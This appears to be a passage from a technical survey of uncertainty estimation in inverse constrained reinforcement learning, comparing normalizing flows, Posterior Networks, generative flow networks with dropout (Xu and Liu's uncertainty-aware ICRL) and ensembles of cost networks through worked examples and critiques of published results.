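Expressing uncertainty about the constraint requires a distribution over the cost function itself. One way to get this is to approximate the posterior over the cost network's weights w with a flow. Louizos and Welling (2017) did this for ordinary neural networks in *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*. They multiplied the mean weights by random factors and modeled the distribution of those factors with a flow, which allows complicated dependence between weights. In their experiments, this gave better predictions and uncertainty estimates than treating the weights as independent.

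For a cost network with weights w and feasibility φ_w, the objective would be

E_q[log p(D | φ_w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)).

This would avoid two faults in the published objective of variational ICRL. The penalty would count the prior once instead of once per visit, so more demonstrations could narrow the posterior. The penalty would also restrain the network in unvisited places, since the same weights determine every feasibility. Each draw of w is a complete cost function, so the swamp could be forbidden throughout in one draw and allowed throughout in another.

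Suppose the network uses ReLUs and squashes a single output into a feasibility between 0 and 1. Far along a ray, almost every draw would then give a feasibility near 0 or 1. If the draws split evenly, the mean would be 0.5 and the standard deviation close to 0.5. That is a reasonable answer for a swamp that is either allowed or forbidden, but it depends on a prior that favours neither and a variational fit that keeps both possibilities.

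The main obstacle is computation, because each draw has its own normalizing term Z(φ_w). Reweighting a shared batch of trajectories would help only for draws close to the constraint used to train the policy.

No published constraint-learning method seems to put a flow over the weights of a cost network, but reinforcement learning has closely related methods. *Randomized Value Functions via Multiplicative Normalizing Flows* (2018) applies Louizos and Welling's approximation to networks that predict future reward, and *Bayesian Exploration Networks* (2023) uses a flow to approximate a posterior over network parameters during exploration. *SAFER* (2022) is closer in subject because it trains a flow together with a posterior over a hidden "safety variable", but that variable summarizes recent states and is not an unknown cost function.

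Flows in safe reinforcement learning more often produce actions than model demonstrations. In *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a flow turns a random vector into an action that satisfies known constraints. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies* (2024) constructs the flow's transformations by hand from the constraint functions. Both methods need to be given the constraints.

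### Density as a count of observations

The other possibility is cheaper because it keeps the Beta distribution and changes only how the network computes α and β. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, developed it for classification. An encoder network maps an input to a short vector z, and a separate flow for each class c gives the density p(z|c). With N_c training examples in class c, the Dirichlet parameter is

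αₖ = 1 + Nₖ p(z|k), for each class k.

A density integrates to 1, so the added counts for class k integrate to Nₖ over the space of vectors z. Training can raise the count in one place only by lowering it elsewhere. Evidential networks don't have this constraint, and their pseudo-counts can grow without limit along a ray.

With two classes, feasible and infeasible, this gives a Beta distribution that starts from Beta(1, 1). At a place with 49 feasible observations and one infeasible, the result is Beta(50, 2). Suppose the number of observations falls off with distance like a normal curve, while the ratio stays at 49 to 1.

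| Distance from the centre, in standard deviations | Pseudo-observations | Mean feasibility | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.017 | 0.50 | 0.288 |

With softplus outputs, the standard deviation fell towards zero with distance, but here it returns to that of the prior.

Charpentier and colleagues measured how well the pseudo-count separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, using the area under a precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect. On motor-sensor readings with two classes held out of training, their network scored 89, compared with 51 for an ensemble and 41 for dropout. Replacing the flow with ordinary outputs reduced the score to 31. After training on CIFAR-10 photographs, the network scored 78 at detecting pictures of house numbers, compared with 54 for dropout. With other encoders, it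 scored as low as 58 on the same test.

These are strong results for detection, but the size of the pseudo-count is harder to justify. A density is a probability per unit of volume, so N_c p(z|c) depends on the scale of z, which training determines. Doubling every coordinate in a six-dimensional space divides the pseudo-count by 64. One published test suggests that this sensitivity matters in practice. When Charpentier and colleagues trained the flow on top of a finished encoder, accuracy was 98% with a layer that standardizes the coordinates of z and 15% without it.

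The encoder can also discard a difference that matters. If a robot's task depended only on its x-position during training, the encoder may ignore y. A swamp with a familiar x and an unfamiliar y would then have the same z as a busy road and receive the road's pseudo-count.

*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the same idea to predicting future reward. It reports a proof that the epistemic uncertainty of this kind of model increases far from the training data. The proof does not cover unfamiliar points closer to the data, where uncertainty increases only if the flow gives those points a low density.

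### High density for unfamiliar data

Flows trained directly on images often fail to give low density to unfamiliar images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, an image flow, on CIFAR-10 photographs and measured the density it gave to images of house numbers. CIFAR-10 test photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers averaged 2.389, where lower values mean higher density. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the geometric mean density of the house numbers was about 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of the test photographs.

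A flow trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher density to handwritten digits (1.833 versus 2.958 bits per dimension, where lower means higher density). The failure was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. A flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to the photographs, so the failure was not symmetric. Flows with a constant stretching factor in the density formula failed too, although that factor had at first seemed responsible. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that the cause is the data's average and variance, because house numbers vary less than photographs do.

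The same thing can happen even when the density is exactly right. Suppose the 121 state and action variables of the simulated Ant were independent and standard normal in the demonstrations. The squared distance from the average would then be close to 121 for almost every demonstrated state-action pair. A pair in which every variable was half as far from its average as usual would have a squared distance of about 30, and its density would be roughly 10¹⁹ times that of a typical demonstration. Yet experts would practically never produce such a pair, because the region this close to the average is so small that it holds almost no probability despite its high density. A pseudo-count based on this density would therefore be highest in a pose that no expert had ever taken.

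*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) adds an explanation based on architecture. The flows it studies copy some pixels, predict the rest from the copies, and give a high density when the predictions are accurate. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in any image, so a flow trained on images of clothing predicts the pixels of a handwritten digit just as well. Later layers also recover information about hidden pixels that earlier layers stored in the visible ones.

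Many densities fit a training set equally well and differ only in how they distribute probability away from the data. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the architecture determines this more than the training objective does. Their flows could separate two image sets when trained explicitly to do so, and limiting the capacity of the networks inside the flow improved detection of out-of-distribution images. Training on features that describe an image's content also helped, which is consistent with Charpentier and colleagues' decision to estimate density on an encoder's output.

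Later papers disagree about how much a better architecture helps. Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues (2021) claim in *InFlow* that an attention mechanism lets flows detect outliers reliably without training on any. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) tested five flow architectures in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* and concluded that their likelihoods are untrustworthy, because simpler images concentrate in high-density regions. They found that treating an image's complexity as a separate variable reduces the problem.

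All of this evidence comes from images, whereas a robot's state has no neighbouring pixels and far fewer dimensions. For the Swimmer, which has 12 state and action variables, the same half-distance calculation gives a factor of only 90. The problem may therefore be mild for simple robots and serious for the Ant. *Normalizing Flow Ensembles for Rich Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Modeling* (Berry and Meger, 2023) models randomness in the data with a flow and estimates epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement between several flows, in control tasks such as Pendulum and Hopper.

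### Low density where the evidence is strong

Even with a perfect density estimate, a rule based only on density would be wrong about the bridge with the lion. Experts visited neither the bridge nor the swamp, so a flow trained on their demonstrations assigns both a density near zero, and the rule assigns both Beta(1, 1). That is right for the swamp, but for the bridge it ignores the reward that the experts gave up. In the three-action example, the exact posterior for the tempting action B has a mean of 0.017 and a standard deviation of 0.019, while the density rule gives 0.5 and 0.289.

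Posterior Networks avoid this in classification because their training data include examples of every class. An ICRL version could use the learner's trajectories as infeasible examples, with one flow for expert pairs and another for nominal ones, but the learner also visits feasible areas. On a stretch of road with 50 expert visits and 50 learner visits, the result would be Beta(51, 51), which assigns, with high confidence, a probability of about 0.5 that the experts' own route is forbidden.

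A better design would fit the mean m with an ordinary cost network, using the likelihood, and use density only to set the pseudo-count n. The Beta parameters would be α = 1 + nm and β = 1 + n(1 − m), where n is the number of visits by experts and the learner. For action B, with m = 0.017 and 50 visits, this gives a Beta distribution with mean 0.036 and standard deviation 0.025, which is close to the exact posterior. Action C has almost no visits, so its distribution stays close to Beta(1, 1).

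This design has been derived but not tested experimentally, and its count n is flawed because the learner can make any number of visits in a simulator. After 10,000 visits, the standard deviation for B would be 0.0013, although the expert has still made only ten choices. Capping n at ten avoids this but gives a standard deviation of 0.08, which is four times too wide. The exact posterior for B is about as narrow as 42 direct observations would make it, while the same ten choices provide almost no information about C. This difference comes from the rewards, and a density over states and actions contains no information about them.

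## Generative flow networks and dropout for data the experts did not supply

A density model can show where demonstrations are missing but can't supply them. Xu and Liu (2024) try to do so in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, uncertainty-aware ICRL, trains one generator on the experts' trajectories and another on the learner's, and adds their output to the training data. It also uses dropout to get many versions of the cost network, and its objective starts from a penalty on disagreement between those versions.

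Both generators are generative flow networks, which readers often mistake for normalizing flows. A generative flow network builds a trajectory one action at a time and assigns each step an amount called "flow", like water in a system of pipes.

### Inflow equals outflow

Water enters at the start state and drains at the final states, and each final state drains an amount equal to its reward. Write F(s,a) for the water that leaves state s through action a, and F(s) for all the water that passes through s. Flow matching requires that for every state s′ after the start,

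Σ F(s,a) over all steps into s′ = R(s′) + Σ F(s′,a′) over all steps out of s′.

The generator chooses action a in state s with probability F(s,a)/F(s). If the flow matches everywhere, the generator ends in each final state with probability proportional to its reward. If two final states have rewards of 3 and 1, it reaches the first 75% of the time, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner would learn to go there every time. *CFlowNets* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to continuous control because it encourages exploration.

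Xu and Liu give a reward of 1 to the last state of each recorded trajectory and 0 to everything else. They train two networks, one on expert trajectories and one on nominal ones.

This reward determines where trajectories should end, but not how they get there. In the two-bridge example, both bridges lead to the same goal. If the goal receives one unit of flow, the flows over the upper and lower bridges must add up to 1, and any split satisfies the matching condition. A generator that sends half its trajectories past the lion satisfies this condition as well as one that sends none.

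### Sampled actions and a network for parent states

With continuous actions the sums become integrals that nobody can compute exactly, so Li and colleagues estimate them from random actions. For a recorded state sₜ, the algorithm draws M actions uniformly, and evaluating the flow network at sₜ with each of them gives the outflow. The inflow is harder, because it requires the parent states, the ones from which each action would have led to sₜ. A second network G, called the retrieval network, learns from recorded transitions to predict the previous state from the next state and the action. The loss is

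L = Σₜ { log[ε + Σₘ exp F(G(sₜ,aₘ), aₘ)] − log[ε + λR(sₜ) + Σₘ exp F(sₜ,aₘ)] }².

F is now the logarithm of the flow, so the formula contains exponentials. Comparing logarithms stops the large flows near the start from dominating the loss. The small constant ε avoids taking the logarithm of zero, and λ puts the reward on the same scale as a sum over M actions.

Xu and Liu estimate each flow from 50 sampled actions, which is few for the simulated Ant's eight action variables. If the experts' actions filled half the range of each variable, they would occupy 1/256 of the action space, and 50 random draws would include at least one of them only 18% of the time. The theory of Li and colleagues also assumes that exactly one action links each pair of successive states, but Xu and Liu add random noise to the robots' movements. Many parent states can therefore lead to the same next state, and a retrieval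 network trained on squared error predicts their average.

A more serious problem is that Xu and Liu's algorithm trains only on the given dataset, in which every trajectory ends with a reward of 1. Li and colleagues' generator collects its own trajectories, so the loss can correct flow that leads to an unrewarded end. On Xu and Liu's dataset, if the flow has the same value for every state and action, inflow equals outflow at each recorded state, and the right choice of value also matches the reward at the ends. (The printed formula also counts outflow from final states, so the mismatch there is never quite zero, but it shrinks towards zero as the flow value grows.) A generator with constant flow picks its actions uniformly at random.

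So the published loss alone does not make the expert network imitate experts. Training may still find something better than a constant, but Xu and Liu show generated trajectories only for grid worlds. There they use a discrete version, based on other work, that uses a rule called trajectory balance.

### Labels from the generator

To generate a trajectory, the algorithm starts from an initial state. At each step it draws 10,000 random actions, picks one with probability proportional to its flow, and executes it in the environment, until the episode ends. The trajectories therefore obey the real dynamics, but generating them requires an environment where exploration is safe. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) points out that such exploration is often costly or unsafe in safety-critical settings, although it does no harm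 in a simulator.

The environment supplies the next state but not whether the experts would have allowed it, so Xu and Liu label each generated trajectory by the network that produced it. Trajectories from the expert network count as feasible and join the demonstrations, while those from the nominal network count as infeasible and join the learner's trajectories. No later step checks these labels. The usual ICRL update then raises log φ along the first group and lowers it along the second. If the expert network generates a trajectory over the lower bridge, the update makes that bridge look safer.

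### Dropout masks and mutual information

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting by switching off a random subset of a network's units at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani later reinterpreted it as variational inference (reviewed in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, 2026). Each pattern of switched-off units, called a mask, gives a slightly different network, and the distribution over masks serves as an approximate posterior over weights. To estimate uncertainty, a user leaves dropout on after training, runs the same input through many masks, and measures the spread of the outputs.

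Xu and Liu measure this spread with mutual information, following Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*. Let φₘ be the feasibility that mask m assigns, φ̄ the average over M masks, and H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x) the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability x. The estimate is

I = H(φ̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(φₘ).

In theory, I is the information that a feasible-or-infeasible label would provide about the weights. It is zero when all the masks agree, because the label then cannot help choose between them.

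| Feasibility under two masks | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

The first three rows have the same average feasibility, so the same cost, and only the mutual information separates them.

The same formula gives the mutual information for an exact posterior if we average over the posterior instead of over masks. In the three-action example, it is 0.19 for the unrewarding action C, whose posterior is almost uniform, and about 0.01 for the tempting action B, which the expert very probably avoided because of a constraint. A good approximation should therefore have clearly higher mutual information in the swamp than on the lion's bridge.

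### From a penalty on disagreement to a bonus for entropy

Xu and Liu start from the usual ICRL objective and subtract α times the mutual information at a trajectory τ̄ that lies outside the training data. Written out, the penalty is

−α [H(φ̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(φₘ)].

They then remove the first entropy. They call it independent of the weights and note that it would be zero if the dataset already contained τ̄ and its label, which is their reason for generating more trajectories. The objective that remains is the ICRL objective on the enlarged dataset plus

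+α (1/M) Σₘ H(φₘ),

a bonus for entropy in each mask's own prediction.

The step does not hold for the quantity Smith and Gal estimate. They compute φ̄ by averaging the predictions φₘ of the same masks that appear in the second term, so when training changes the weights, each φₘ changes and so does φ̄. *OFAL* (2025), a method for choosing which examples to label, gives the same estimate.

Both terms are averages over the posterior. If the posterior is fixed, both are constants and there is nothing to optimize. If training changes the approximate posterior, both change. Saying that the first entropy refers to the exact posterior, which averages over all possible weights and so depends on no particular ones, therefore does not justify the step, because the same is true of the second term.

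The gradients show how much the omission matters. The derivative of H(x) is −logit(x), where logit(x) = log[x/(1 − x)]. The full penalty therefore pushes each φₘ with strength

(α/M) [logit(φ̄) − logit(φₘ)],

which draws every mask towards the average. The bonus pushes with strength −(α/M) logit(φₘ), which draws every mask towards 0.5. Suppose one mask gives 0.9 and the average is 0.95. The full penalty would raise that mask's feasibility, and the bonus lowers it.

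The bonus can even reward an increase in the quantity it is meant to reduce. If two masks both give 0.01, their mutual information is zero. Moving one of them to 0.5 raises the average entropy from 0.06 to 0.37, which increases the bonus, but it also raises the mutual information from 0 to 0.19. The mutual information returns to zero only when both masks reach 0.5.

The feasibility that the entropy bonus favours at a single step also depends on whether the code computes entropy per step or per trajectory. The formula computes it per trajectory, so the bonus is largest when the product of the step feasibilities is 0.5. Over 500 steps, that requires a feasibility of about 0.9986 at each step. The bonus as written therefore pushes steps towards "allowed", but only weakly unless their feasibilities are already close to 1, because otherwise the product is almost zero. A per-step bonus would push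 every feasibility towards 0.5. The paper also doesn't specify where τ̄ comes from during training, since its algorithm lists only the two enlarged datasets.

Liu and colleagues, including Xu, present the derivation slightly differently in their survey. They keep the first entropy in the intermediate objective and say that the generated trajectories reduce it. They do not call this entropy independent of the weights, but their final formula also omits it.

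### Measuring uncertainty or training it away

Neither version of the objective gives the user a measure of uncertainty. The policy receives a single cost, 1 − φ, and Xu and Liu do not report the mutual information for any trajectory. They treat epistemic uncertainty as a source of error to remove during training.

If the penalty worked as intended, leaving dropout on after training would show little spread between masks on trajectories outside the data, because training had pushed the masks to agree there. For action C, the mutual information should stay near 0.19 until the experts provide more evidence, so a network trained to bring it to zero would be misleading about the swamp. It would be safer to compute the mutual information but leave it out of the objective, and to collect demonstrations where it is high.

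A similar question applies to the generated trajectories, because they count as evidence but do not come from experts. We can work out their effect in the three-action example by adding generated choices labeled "feasible" to the ten real choices of A.

| Generated choices added | Posterior mean for that action | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None, action B | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| One choice of B | 0.034 | 0.028 |
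| Ten choices of B | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| None, action C | 0.495 | 0.289 |
| One choice of C | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Ten choices of C | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Ten generated visits to the swamp turn near-complete ignorance into a confident judgment that it is safe. They affect B less because the expert's real choices are strong evidence against it, but they still raise its feasibility elevenfold.

The nominal generator can cause the opposite error. When both unknown feasibilities are 0.5, the learner's own policy picks C in only 0.07% of cases. If half the nominal set came from a generator that acts at random, C would make up a sixth of the set, and the gradient would push its feasibility down more than 200 times as hard as it should. If both generators were random and each supplied half of its set, the two pushes would nearly cancel, and the augmentation would have almost no effect on C.

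### The case for generated trajectories

Xu and Liu have good reason to accept some of this risk. When demonstrations are few, ICRL methods tend to forbid safe routes that no expert took.

Xu and Liu illustrate the remedy on three grid layouts. The point-estimate method of Anwar and colleagues marks some cells as constrained that the true constraint does not cover. The expert generator produces a route missing from the small expert dataset, and the uncertainty-aware method's map no longer has the redundant constraints. This is the intended effect, and it is likely to help in an open area with many safe routes to the goal.

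The evidence is a set of maps that readers compare by eye, with no count of wrongly marked cells. The full method also trains its policy differently from the point-estimate method, so the difference between the maps may not be due entirely to the generated trajectories.

Labelling generated routes as safe works like a prior belief that a route is probably allowed if it ends where experts ended. That belief is more reasonable for an open field than for a river with one guarded bridge. The penalty that Anwar and colleagues use encodes a similar preference, and an engineer can set its strength directly. In the uncertainty-aware method, the strength depends on how many trajectories the expert network generates and where they go. The paper's list of main settings omits the number of generated trajectories, α and the dropout rate.

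### How dropout behaves where data are missing

Even without the entropy bonus, the spread between dropout masks would be a doubtful guide to the swamp. Xu and Liu's cost network for the Half-Cheetah has a single hidden layer of 20 units. Suppose φ is a sigmoid of a logit L, and that each unit contributes L/20. Dropout switches each unit off with probability p and multiplies the others by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average unchanged. The standard deviation of the logit across masks is then

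L √(p / (20(1 − p))),

which is 0.075L when p = 0.1. The formula does not contain the number of demonstrations. Duplicating the dataset leaves the spread unchanged unless it also changes the weights.

If the hidden units are ReLUs, L usually grows with distance from the data, and its spread grows in proportion. At L = 10 the standard deviation is 0.75, so even a mask three standard deviations below the average gives a feasibility of 0.9996. The network then classifies the swamp as safe under every mask. If the units' contributions partly cancel, some masks can give a feasibility of 0 far from the data while others give 1. With a split of 90% to 10%, the mutual information would settle at 0.33. But the split depends on the weights that training produced, not on how much evidence exists about the swamp.

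*Concrete Dropout* (2017) makes the uncertainty depend on the amount of data by letting training adjust the dropout rate. In a test on a cart with a pendulum, both the rate and the uncertainty fell as the learner collected more data. Earlier reinforcement-learning work had either fixed the rate, often at 0.1 in the paper's example of a dynamics model, or lowered it on a schedule. Adapting the rate lets the overall spread shrink with more data, but one rate per layer cannot on its own make the spread wide in the swamp and narrow on the road.

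Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested dropout's uncertainty estimates on a curve with one input. They trained on 15, 50 or 150 points, left a gap in the middle of the range, and compared dropout with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network with sampled weights. Both Bayesian methods became less certain inside the gap and beyond the data. The dropout network's uncertainty stayed nearly constant across the whole range, and was sometimes lower where data were missing than where they were present.

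A second test used two inputs and had no training data for a rippled part of the surface. The dropout network made large errors in this gap, but its estimated uncertainty was the same there as elsewhere. Combining dropout networks that started from different random weights gave wider intervals in the gaps. Djupskås and colleagues say that more experiments are needed before rejecting dropout altogether. Their tests used simple regression problems and one main architecture, but dropout failed on their one-input example, which is close to the question about the swamp.

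Xu and Liu use dropout for their posterior and take their measure from Smith and Gal, who had already found places where dropout was too certain in a network trained on handwritten digits. Smith and Gal proposed combining several dropout models. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* gives an explanation that it credits to Fort and colleagues. Very different sets of weights can fit the same data, but common variational approximations stay close to one of them. Networks near that solution may extrapolate in similar ways even when other solutions would not.

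Mutual information also isn't always the best uncertainty measure to compute from the dropout masks. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) tested whether uncertainty could identify the retinal images on which a classifier should withhold its prediction. With dropout, the entropy of the average prediction did better than mutual information, scoring 0.249 against 0.425 (lower is better). The paper suggests that dropout's posterior is too coarse, and that the entropy carries an extra signal from randomness in the data.

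With few masks, chance can also make the uncertainty estimate too high. *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning by Integrating Dropout Uncertainty* (2023) reports that the estimate depends heavily on which masks the program draws, and that an unlucky draw can inflate it where data is plentiful. The paper's method draws a fixed set of masks at the start of each episode and reuses masks from that set, which makes the estimates steadier.

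### Results on grids, robots and highways

These objections concern the method's estimates of uncertainty, but it trained policies well. Xu and Liu used the tasks and baselines from the benchmark for the Beta method and added randomness to the dynamics. On 7-by-7 grids, the environment replaced 1% of the agent's actions with random ones. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the target without entering a forbidden cell, and 0 otherwise. Each table entry gives the violation rate, then the reward.

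| Method | Layout 1 | Layout 2 | Layout 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty-aware ICRL | 0.13 / 0.65 | 0.09 / 0.68 | 0.34 / 0.36 |
| Beta method | 0.35 / 0.54 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 0.45 / 0.05 |
| Point estimate | 0.53 / 0.24 | 0.33 / 0.53 | 0.63 / 0.03 |
| Classifier | 0.33 / 0.45 | 0.19 / 0.72 | 0.58 / 0.13 |

The uncertainty-aware method had the fewest violations on every layout. Only the classifier earned more reward, and only on the second layout. When actions were random only 0.1% of the time, the uncertainty-aware method's violation rates were 0.09, 0.07 and 0.38, compared with 0.19, 0.28 and 0.53 for the Beta method. The published grid table does not include the spread between runs.

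The robot experiments added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each movement and used four random seeds. The experts supplied ten trajectories for the Half-Cheetah and 50 for each of the other robots.

| Robot | Violations, uncertainty-aware | Violations, Beta | Feasible reward, uncertainty-aware | Feasible reward, Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 7% | 57% | 1,714 | 615 |
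| Ant | 42% | 37% | 1,314 | 642 |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 400 | 92 |
| Swimmer | 86% | 88% | 177 | 106 |
| Pendulum | 52% | 91% | 0.26 | 0.14 |

The method earned the most reward on all five robots. It reduced violations greatly on Half-Cheetah, substantially on Pendulum and hardly at all on Swimmer. On Ant, only the point estimate had more violations, but the standard deviation was 17 percentage points, so the method's difference from the Beta method there may well be due to chance. No method violated the constraint on Walker, so only reward can be compared there.

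The Beta method's 57% on Half-Cheetah is far from the 0% it achieved in the original benchmark. Xu and Liu say that they controlled the noise and the number of demonstrations to test robustness, and that the baselines ignore one or both of these difficulties. The comparison is a fair test of those conditions, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result.

In the highway task with a speed limit of 40 metres per second, Xu and Liu added noise to the car's controls. Their method earned the highest reward with a low violation rate. The adversarial baseline had the fewest violations but drove too cautiously to earn much reward. When they added a second rule requiring a minimum gap between cars, rewards fell considerably but the ranking on reward stayed the same.

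### Which part produced the gains

Xu and Liu's uncertainty-aware method differs from the Beta method in both its treatment of missing data and its policy's response to random dynamics. Its policy optimizer learns the distribution of the total cost and limits the average of the worst outcomes, whereas ordinary ICRL limits the average over all outcomes. This change does not depend on constraint inference. When Xu and Liu gave the Half-Cheetah the true constraint, their optimizer satisfied it better than PPO-Lagrangian, the optimizer used for the Beta method's results. Some of the large gain on Half-Cheetah therefore probably comes from the optimizer rather than from learning the constraint.

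Two ablations try to separate the effects of the generated trajectories and the risk-sensitive limit, each keeping one and dropping the other. Both generally beat the baselines in most robot tasks. So even the version that Xu and Liu describe as not handling epistemic uncertainty tends to do better than the Beta method, which models it.

Comparing the full method with the version without augmentation better isolates the effect of the generated data. Xu and Liu report that augmentation clearly increased reward and reduced violations on Half-Cheetah, Ant and Walker, but made less difference on Swimmer and Pendulum. They explain that a fixed number of demonstrations covers less of a high-dimensional space, so extra trajectories help more there. The results fit this explanation, since the first three robots have 24, 121 and 24 state and action variables and the other two have 12 and 5, but five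 robots provide limited evidence for a trend.

Xu and Liu credit the steadily rising reward on Walker to the risk-sensitive limit, and the version without augmentation shows the same rise. But they set the risk level to 0.95 on Walker, which under their definition means averaging the worst 95% of outcomes. For normally distributed costs, that average is only 0.11 standard deviations above the plain average, compared with 1.27 at the level of 0.25 that they use on Half-Cheetah. If the limit does explain the rise, it is more likely because the optimizer learns a full cost distribution than because it is cautious about bad outcomes.

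No ablation removes only the entropy bonus or only the dropout, so it is unclear from the results whether the mutual-information argument contributes anything. The gain from augmentation could also come from having more data of any kind. A useful control would add the same number of ordinary learner trajectories and repeated demonstrations, without a flow network. On the grids, where the true constraint is known, Xu and Liu could also count wrongly forbidden and wrongly allowed cells with and without augmentation. One layout should place a forbidden cell on an otherwise attractive route to the goal, because a generator that rewards only the destination is most likely to label a forbidden route safe there.

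## Ensembles and generated sets of cost networks

Dropout gives many versions of one trained network, and these versions tend to extrapolate in similar ways. An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same task, and their disagreement is used as a measure of uncertainty. In ordinary prediction problems, ensembles are the baseline that other methods have to beat. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* reports that they consistently outperformed approximate Bayesian methods in several independent benchmarks, although their lead narrowed once researchers calibrated the individual members.

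No published ICRL method appears to use an ensemble of cost networks as its posterior. Ensembles of other kinds of network are common in neighbouring work. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses one to predict a robot's next observation. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) pairs an ensemble of dynamics networks with a cost classifier made of decision trees, and trains the classifier on recorded violations, which ICRL does not have. We therefore have to predict how an ensemble of cost networks would behave from the ICRL likelihood and from experience with ensembles of policies, value networks and dynamics networks.

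### Building an ensemble and reading it

An ensemble consists of M cost networks with the same design but different random initial weights. Each network can also train on its own bootstrap sample of the demonstrations, made by drawing N trajectories at random with replacement from the N available, so some trajectories appear more than once and others not at all. With ten demonstrations, each has a 35% chance of being left out of a given sample. If only one demonstration takes a certain route, about a third of the networks train without it and are more likely to treat that route as forbidden.

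Resampling makes the ensemble members differ where there is little evidence, but it can't do so where there is none. In the three-action example, every bootstrap sample contains ten choices of A, so only the random initial weights can make the members differ in the costs they assign to B and C.

After training, the ensemble gives M feasibility values, φₘ(s,a), for any state and action. The policy can use the mean cost, 1 − (1/M) Σₘ φₘ(s,a), and the standard deviation across members serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. To make the policy more cautious, an engineer can add a multiple of that deviation to the mean or use the highest cost that any member assigns.

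Each ensemble member is a complete function, so it can treat neighbouring states alike. Suppose five members give the whole swamp feasibilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. A route with 1,000 steps in the swamp costs 100, 200, 500, 800 or 900, depending on the member, with a standard deviation of 354. Independent draws from a uniform Beta gave a standard deviation of 9 for the same route.

This advantage disappears if the engineer takes the worst member separately at every step. Suppose one member forbids only the western half of the swamp and another only the eastern half. A route with 50 steps in each half costs 50 under either member, but the stepwise worst case is 100, which neither member assigns. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, raise this objection to ensembles of value networks, which predict future reward. They prove that the usual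 rule, taking the lowest predicted value for each action, is equivalent to guarding against every combination of values in a box around the members' predictions. They mainly use an ellipsoid instead, because it can reflect correlations between actions. For constraints, a simple remedy is to add up each member's cost over the whole trajectory before choosing the worst.

Penalizing the spread is difficult because the right multiple varies between tasks. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) subtracts κ standard deviations from the value that an ensemble of value networks predicts. With one random seed, raising κ from 0 to 1 lowered the score from 82.5 to 77.4 on a simulated walking task and from 58.1 to 13.7 on a hopping task. Upadhyay points out that the same raw spread can mean high uncertainty in one task and low uncertainty in another. Feasibilities always lie between 0 and 1, which would make the scale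 of a cost ensemble easier to interpret, but the spread of a total cost still grows with the length of the route.

### One policy cannot train every member

A dynamics network needs only a fixed set of recorded transitions, so all members of a dynamics ensemble can train on the same data. Cost networks in ICRL can't. The likelihood gradient for member m is

Σᵢ ∇log φₘ(τᵢ) − N · Eₘ[∇log φₘ(τ)],

where Eₘ is an average over trajectories from the policy that is optimal under that member's own constraint. To save computation, an engineer might train one policy on the mean constraint and use its trajectories for everyone. This biases every member that differs from the mean.

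Suppose one ensemble member assigns the tempting action B a feasibility of 0.5 and another assigns it 0.01. A policy trained on the first member alone would choose B 79% of the time, and one trained on the second alone would choose it 7% of the time. A shared policy trained on the mean feasibility, 0.255, chooses B 65% of the time, so the push against B is slightly too weak for the first member and more than nine times too strong for the second.

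The bias also means that disagreement between members no longer depends on the amount of data. For example, another expert might choose A and B equally often where an unconstrained agent would choose B 88% of the time. The likelihood is then highest when B's feasibility is 0.135. If each member adjusts the logarithm of its feasibility, a shared policy gives all members the same gradient, so the ratio between their feasibilities stays constant. Two members that start at 0.6 and 0.3 end at 0.18 and 0.09. The shared policy then matches the expert and training stops, although neither member's own policy would match. Observing more of the expert's choices does not change the gap between the members.

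With separate policies, both members would reach 0.135, apart from differences caused by their bootstrap samples. The standard deviation would then be about 0.27/√N for N choices, so it would shrink with more data, as epistemic uncertainty should, to 0.027 after a hundred choices and 0.0027 after ten thousand.

Training separate policies multiplies the computation required, which is already large. The robot experiments of Subramanian and colleagues took 80 hours on average, so five such runs would take 400 hours of computing on the same hardware, and running them in parallel would shorten the wait without reducing the computation. The engineer must also train a final policy on the combined cost function. Qiao and colleagues already train multiple policies at a smaller scale, one for each type of expert.

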